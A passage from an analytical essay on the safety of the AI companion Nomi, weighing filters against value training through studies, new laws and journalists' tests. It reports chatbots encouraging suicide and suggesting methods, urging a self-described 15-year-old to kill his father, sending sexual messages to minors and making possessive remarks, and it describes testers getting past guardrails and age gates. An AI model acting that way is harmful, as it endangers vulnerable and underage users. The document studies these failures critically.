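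The best model, GPT-4o, agreed with the annotator's final labels on 86 per cent of conversations, and the worst on 26 per cent. Self-harm was among the harder categories. For 17 of the 20 models, fewer than 80 per cent of the conversations they labelled as self-harm or suicide belonged in that category. The best model for this category, a small version of the open model family Qwen, reached 93 per cent, so accurate labelling doesn't necessarily need an expensive model.

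Models also differed widely in how often they raised false alarms. The same small Qwen model wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless conversations, while Mistral Medium 3 wrongly flagged about 90 per cent (417 of 465). Some models were misled by a role-play about a kidnapping, in which nobody was in danger. Such errors support Chai's point about fiction and give Cardinell a good reason to worry about filters that interrupt people.

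The false-alarm rates would probably be lower in everyday use. The researchers kept only conversations that at least four of the six screening models had flagged as unsafe, so the harmless ones were unusually easy to mistake for unsafe ones. The labels are also not fully independent of the models. The annotator's first judgements agreed only moderately with the models' combined vote, and the annotator then revised them while looking at the models' answers.

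More importantly for the second invented message, Ren and colleagues did not report how many cases of self-harm each model missed. A model that flags only the obvious cases can be right nearly every time and still miss most people in danger. The conversations averaged seven messages, so the study also can't show how much remembering months of a user's life helps a companion.

### What the law now requires

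California law requires some of this. To offer a companion chatbot there, a company must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's summary of the law, the protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The company must also publish details of the protocol on its website. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) says companies must also disclose that the chatbot is not human and follow extra rules for minors.

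The duty to refer users in crisis covers adults, so Nomi's age limit doesn't remove it. Glimpse AI told eSafety that it made no referral when it detected self-harm, a practice that would not satisfy the duty. Value training might form part of a protocol, but a companion with discretion over when to mention a helpline could hardly guarantee that users receive the required notification.

The law, however, lets companies choose much of the wording, which leaves room for a friendly tone. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), written to comply with the law, commits the company's chatbot Pi to acknowledging the user's distress, encouraging them to seek support and directing them to local crisis services. California in effect requires the recommendation that Cardinell would leave to a Nomi's judgement.

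New York also requires companion companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and other states have followed. Wrigley and Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, describe state legislatures as moving rapidly. Many of the laws leave it unclear when and how a company should step in, according to a summary of their article by PYMNTS, a business news site. A company could therefore comply by using a crude word list that misses the user who gave away the dog.

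In Australia, codes that took full effect on 9 March 2026 require companion chatbots to provide crisis and mental-health information, and to either prevent sexually explicit content or check users' ages. Nomi's honor system would not be enough for a service that allows sexual content. eSafety warned that a company that disobeys a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. Nomi has promised further age checks, and eSafety says the company has also made or planned other improvements, including better detection of self-harm and child-abuse material.

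It is unclear how far Glimpse AI has carried out these changes, or whether it has published the protocol that California requires. eSafety's guide to Nomi links to the company's privacy policy, terms, complaints policy and support pages, but not to a crisis protocol. The guide does not list all of the company's documents, so the company may have published a protocol elsewhere.

Australia's parliament went further on 25 November 2026 by passing a law that makes technology companies responsible for preventing online harm, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the lower house had amended the bill to protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them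 in place of human relationships. Filtering individual messages would do little to prevent this harm, because a child can become dependent on a companion that never writes anything objectionable.

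## What critics say, and what tests of Nomi have shown

Most public criticism of Nomi stems from a few conversations in 2025 in which the chatbot encouraged suicide or violence. Glimpse AI replied that the testers had manipulated the chatbot.

### Whether a guardrail is censorship

Al Nowatzki, the podcaster whose complaint prompted the support specialist's remark about censorship, wrote back that there was "nothing morally or ethically wrong with censoring them", since chatbots have no thoughts or feelings. According to Guo, the specialist did not answer, and Nowatzki lost access to the company's Discord chat for a week without explanation.

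Meetali Jain, a lawyer for Megan Garcia in the suit against Character.AI, told Guo that what Nomi calls censorship is just guardrails. She also objected to the idea that AI is a sentient being that people can manage but never fully tame. Jonathan May, a researcher at the University of Southern California who works on empathetic chatbots, called it "irresponsible" to say that a model has a self. He thought Nomi's promise of a companion "with memory and a soul" went far beyond normal marketing.

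These are good answers to the specialist. Glimpse AI chose the examples, ratings and instructions that shape everything a Nomi writes, so a filter would be one more design decision by the same company. May's objection also matters in practice, because a user who believes a companion has a soul may give its advice more weight.

But they barely weaken Cardinell's own argument, which rests on the user's freedom. A library that removes a book restricts its readers, even though the book has no feelings. The company itself has blurred the two arguments. The Conversation quotes it as saying that Nomi is "built on freedom of expression" and that AI must stay uncensored to live up to its potential. Raffaele Ciriello, the researcher who wrote that article, replied that even the First Amendment to the US Constitution has exceptions, such as incitement to violence. The legal comparison helps neither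 side much, since the First Amendment limits what governments may forbid, and Glimpse AI would only be limiting its own product.

The appeal to freedom, like the bedroom comparison, is much weaker when a user wants instructions for suicide, because someone who asks for them on a terrible night may be glad a week later that they got no answer.

### Whether the trained character holds

Nowatzki, who was 46 and not suicidal, performs his strangest chatbot conversations on his podcast. He had spent five months talking to Erin, a Nomi he had set up as a romantic partner. In their story another woman shot Erin dead, and Nowatzki told the chatbot to speak from the afterlife. In late January 2025 he said he wanted to be where Erin was, and the chatbot approved. When he spelled out that this meant killing himself, it still approved and suggested methods. He then asked for encouragement, and it told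 him to do it.

A story like this could easily cause a model to respond badly, because its characters keep talking after they die. Nowatzki wondered about that too, and in early February he tried again with a new companion, Crystal, on the default settings. He talked about despair and suicidal thoughts, and he says the chatbot recommended methods within six prompts. He had also switched on unprompted messages, and the next day he found two from Crystal, one supporting his decision to kill himself and the other telling him not to second-guess it.

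After an anonymous tip-off, Ciriello opened a free account, described his companion as a 16-year-old girl and set it to "role-playing" and "explicit". In a conversation of less than 90 minutes, the chatbot agreed to lower the character's age to eight, took part in scenes of sexual abuse and gave advice on kidnapping a child. When Ciriello pretended to feel guilty and suicidal, it encouraged him to end his life and told him how. It then helped him plan a bombing. Glimpse AI later told eSafety that it blocked descriptions of characters who appeared to be children. Ciriello had stated the age outright, so the company either added that filter after his test or had one that didn't work.

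The third tester, Samuel McCarthy, an IT professional in Victoria, Australia, recorded his screen and gave the video to the national broadcaster. According to ABC's *'We should kill him'* (2025), he gave his Nomi an interest in violence and knives and then posed as a 15-year-old. When he said that he hated his father and sometimes wanted to kill him, the chatbot immediately agreed that they should kill him. When he told it that this was "real life" and that his father was asleep upstairs, it urged him to do it. It also sent him sexual messages and said it "did not care" that he was under age. Henry Fraser, a law lecturer at Queensland University of Technology, has seen the whole transcript, according to RNZ's *AI chatbot hatches murder scheme* (2025).

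The company blamed the testers in the first two cases. An unnamed representative told Guo that "malicious users" could still try to get around Nomi's "natural prosocial instincts", and that the company welcomed reports that helped it strengthen the chatbot's defences. In an unsigned statement to The Conversation, the company suggested that Ciriello had tried to "gaslight" the model. It did not respond to Guo about Crystal's messages or to ABC about McCarthy's recording.

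Ciriello made each request worse than the last, so parts of his test can fairly be called manipulation. But neither he nor McCarthy needed a technical trick. Ciriello chose modes that the app offers, and McCarthy used its ordinary options for customising a companion, so a definition of "attack" that covered their methods would also cover a lot of normal use.

Nowatzki's second test is harder to explain away, because he had dropped the custom settings and the story that might have confused Erin. The messages the app sent without any new prompt from him are worse still, and no safeguard stopped them.

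However, we can't tell from a few transcripts how often Nomi fails. Suppose 3,000 users each talk to a Nomi once about suicide, and it responds dangerously in one conversation in 1,000. The chance of at least one dangerous conversation is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, and journalists are most likely to hear about the dangerous ones. Guo found several complaints about suicide on Nomi's Discord server, going back to 2023, which would be unsurprising even if the failure rate were low.

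Nowatzki's repeat is better evidence because he decided to run it before he knew the result. If Nomi failed in only 1 per cent of such conversations, he would have had a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a failure. The failure he saw makes a very low rate unlikely for conversations like his, but one attempt isn't enough to tell whether the rate is 20 per cent or 90.

Andrew Clark of Boston University ran a more systematic test, reported in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025). He posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots, including Nomi, to support six bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or dating a teacher. Nomi supported five of the six, more than any other chatbot. The article's text implies four, which would still be the most, but the totals in both of its tables require five.

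One of the six ideas was a depressed girl's wish to "cross over" and join her AI friends in eternity. Nomi and Replika, the two companion apps in the test, did not recognise that she meant suicide. But Clark reports that every chatbot responded firmly to explicit talk of self-harm, which counts in Nomi's favour and contrasts with what Nowatzki saw. Clark tested each idea once on each chatbot, asked the companions to act as therapists, praised them for being supportive and pressed them for a clear answer. The results are useful for comparing the chatbots under pressure, but they don't measure how often the chatbots fail in everyday use.

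Researchers have measured such rates for Nomi's rivals. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) classified 15.2 per cent of Replika's responses in 1,674 simulated dialogues as harmful. The rate varied widely by subject, reaching 62.5 per cent in one group of conversations about eating disorders.

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated conversations with people who were thinking about suicide or planning it. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harm, and a language model, GPT-5.4, applied them to the conversations. Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, compared with 5.0 for four general-purpose chatbots. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest average, 1.4, while Grok 4.3, also a general-purpose chatbot, averaged 12.

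Liao and colleagues did not test Nomi, but their results are relevant to the argument about filters. Character.AI had told eSafety that it ran classifiers on both users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and it still did badly, so external checks don't guarantee a safe companion. Claude's result suggests that a chatbot trained for good character can do much better. But Anthropic also uses external safeguards, and the study can't separate their effect from the effect of training.

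Nomi has changed since these tests. Cardinell wrote in June 2025 that the company had taken new safety measures (Sanford, 2025, *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix*). McCarthy's recording became public three months later, though ABC did not say when he had made it. The company added its hidden instruction against encouraging self-harm only after September. The tests show that Nomi's training was not enough in 2025, but not how well the current version behaves.

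### Telling a role-player from someone in danger

Nowatzki was safe, but another user could have typed the same words and meant them. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies chatbots and mental health at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Guo that a user's psychological profile is "a big predictor" of whether a conversation with an AI goes badly. For someone already depressed, he said, an exchange like Nowatzki's "could be the nudge" towards suicide.

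Nowatzki's afterlife story was more realistic than it looks. Clark's fictional girl also wanted to join her AI friends after death, and Garcia's lawsuit alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had told her son to "come home" to it. The company argued that their final conversation did not mention suicide, and Jain answered that "you don't actually have to invoke the word". Her point supports Cardinell's criticism of keyword blocklists, but it also means that a companion has to be very good at recognizing hints, and Nomi was not good at this in Clark's test.

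People who role-play are often vulnerable. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a platform resembling Character.AI and asked 102 adults to chat with its characters for a week. Using questionnaires on depression, loneliness and social anxiety, they placed 45 of the adults, or 44 per cent, in one of three vulnerable groups. The researchers had tried to exclude anyone with a serious mental-health condition, so the share among all users could be higher.

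The content of the conversations was a poor guide to which users were vulnerable. Of the 70 exchanges that the study classed as about self-harm, 36 came from the healthy group. Violent content was also more common in that group, at 13.6 per cent of exchanges, than in any of the vulnerable groups, where it ranged from 4.3 to 5.5 per cent.

This supports Cardinell's view that a companion needs to know the user and not just read the latest message. But Deng and colleagues found that risky content appeared at less predictable times among vulnerable users. They recommend safeguards that adapt to a user's changing mood, and protection that starts at sign-up and considers vulnerability as well as age. Nomi could use its memory to do some of this. Screening new users for depression, however, would mean collecting the kind of personal information that Cardinell says the company mostly does without.

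For the worst replies, the companion doesn't need to know which kind of user it has. Let *p* be the share of people sending a certain message who are in danger, *H* the harm to one of them from a reply that encourages suicide, and *c* the cost to a role-player if the companion declines to write it. Declining is better whenever

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*c*

If only one sender in 1,000 is in danger, the companion should still decline as long as the harm to that person from going along would be more than 999 times as bad as ruining the scene for someone who is safe. Even a slight chance of contributing to a death is much worse than a ruined scene, so a rule against encouraging suicide easily meets this standard. A rule that replaces every sad conversation with a script might not, because it would also fail to help people in danger who stop talking when they see the script.

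Uncertainty can't excuse what happened to McCarthy. He told the chatbot that the situation was real, and it continued.

### Minors and the adults-only rule

The company's usual reply about children is that Nomi is for adults. Common Sense Media tested how well such rules work by having testers pose as teenagers on Nomi, Replika and Character.AI, with help from a mental-health lab at Stanford. The assessment led it to oppose AI companions for anyone under 18. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) lists sexual role-play, harmful advice, racial stereotypes and false claims to be real, mostly without identifying which app produced each.

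Only some of the published findings are clearly about Nomi. *Why AI 'Companions' Are Not Kids' Friends*, by the organisation's chief executive, Steyer (2025), reports that testers easily bypassed Nomi's age gate and that every platform they tested was sycophantic. Duffy quoted a Nomi's answer to a tester who asked whether having a real boyfriend made her unfaithful: "being with someone else would be a betrayal of that promise". Duffy also described a sexual conversation with a supposed 14-year-old, but that took place on Character.AI, and the companion that listed poisonous household chemicals was a Replika.

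The remark about betrayal is a serious fault in a companion, but a filter for sex, violence or self-harm would not catch it. To prevent such remarks, the company would have to train its companions not to be possessive, so on this point the critics depend on value training as much as Cardinell does.

Common Sense Media also rated Character.AI "Unacceptable", although its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of that app describes "some guardrails for teens". The assessment is therefore an argument for keeping minors off companion apps, and provides little evidence about whether Nomi's lack of filters made it worse than its rivals. Robbie Torney, who runs the organisation's AI programmes, addressed the company's other defence. He told Pluribus News' *Safety group to legislators* that developers sometimes say testers have to work hard to find weaknesses, but that his team had found it "all too easy" to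 get past whatever guardrails the three apps had.

Ciriello, who also got in with a false birth date, noticed that the Google Play store rated the app for ages 12 and over, despite the app's adults-only rule. eSafety later found that none of the four companion services it questioned had robust age checks.

Even a much better check at sign-up would miss some children, so how the companion responds when a user says they are a child also matters. Clark gave Nomi ages of 14 to 16, and it readily carried on. McCarthy said he was 15, and the chatbot sent him sexual messages. A companion that can judge each situation should at least be able to act on a plain statement of the user's age. In this case, the company could enforce its own rule without a filter if the model followed that rule.

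No one knows how many minors come to harm this way. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 per cent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The figure is alarming, but the survey covered chatbots in general and relied on what respondents remembered and counted as encouragement. Even a strict age limit would not protect an adult who says what Nowatzki said and means it.

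### What stricter filtering would cost

Some users credit Nomi with saving their lives, and the company told The Conversation that others had overcome trauma and discrimination with its help. Even Nina Vasan, the Stanford psychiatrist who worked on the Common Sense assessment, told Sanford that anecdotal evidence showed companions relieving loneliness, depression and anxiety, though she wanted more research before deciding whether they suit children.

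The nearest thing to a measurement comes from a study of Replika users by Maples and colleagues. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of the research, reports that 3 per cent of the users said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. If companion chatbots did this for even a small fraction of their users worldwide, the benefit would be very large. But the figure is self-reported, and nobody knows how many of these users would have recovered anyway.

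The review suggests that chatbots may help mainly by easing loneliness and steadying people's emotions, and less by handling crises. It also cites a test of 29 commercial chatbots in which none responded adequately to a crisis. If the review is right, a company could restrict what a companion says about suicide methods and keep most of what helps people. A filter that made the companion seem cold or unreliable every day would do much more harm.

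Deng and colleagues found something similar over a shorter period. Users' moods generally rose during a chat, and depression scores fell over the week of use in the two groups that were lonely, anxious and at least moderately depressed. In one of these groups, scores rose again in the week after the chats stopped. The researchers take this as a sign that relief can hide a longer-term decline. I would not put much weight on this result, since the group had ten people, there was no comparison group, and the reported test statistic (*Z* = 1.05) corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.29, not the 0.04 in the paper.

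Restrictions can also send people elsewhere. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found that after Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat, teenagers asked on Reddit for alternatives and small developers went looking for these teenagers. Dennis Colley, who runs the platform HereHaven, said he was "totally trying to capitalise" on people leaving and that his core users were "16 to 25, give or take". Minh Luong built OpenCharacter so that users could bring their own models, including ones without safety training. Noé Campo's Seewa AI promised encrypted conversations, but Campo could read all of them.

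These users lost privacy as well as protection, which should worry Cardinell's critics. But the Bureau relied on developers' accounts and Reddit threads, and did not measure how many people moved. Luong said OpenCharacter had 100,000 users. Even if all of them came from Character.AI, they would be about 0.5 per cent of the 20 million monthly users Character.AI reported in 2024, although dozens of other small platforms were competing for the same people. The users who moved were also leaving because of an age ban, and an adult who occasionally sees a helpline link has much less reason to leave.

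Whether such a move cancels out the benefit of a filter depends on how many people leave and how bad the alternative is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a companion responds dangerously in 10 per cent of crisis conversations, that a filter would cut this to 2 per cent, and that the apps people might move to fail in 20 per cent. If a share *m* of users leave, the overall rate becomes

0.02(1 − *m*) + 0.20*m*

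This stays below the original 10 per cent until about 44 per cent of users have left. The threshold would be lower if the users most at risk were also the most likely to leave, which is possible, since they may be the most attached to a companion that never refuses them. A company could estimate how many users would leave by introducing a narrow filter for some of them first.
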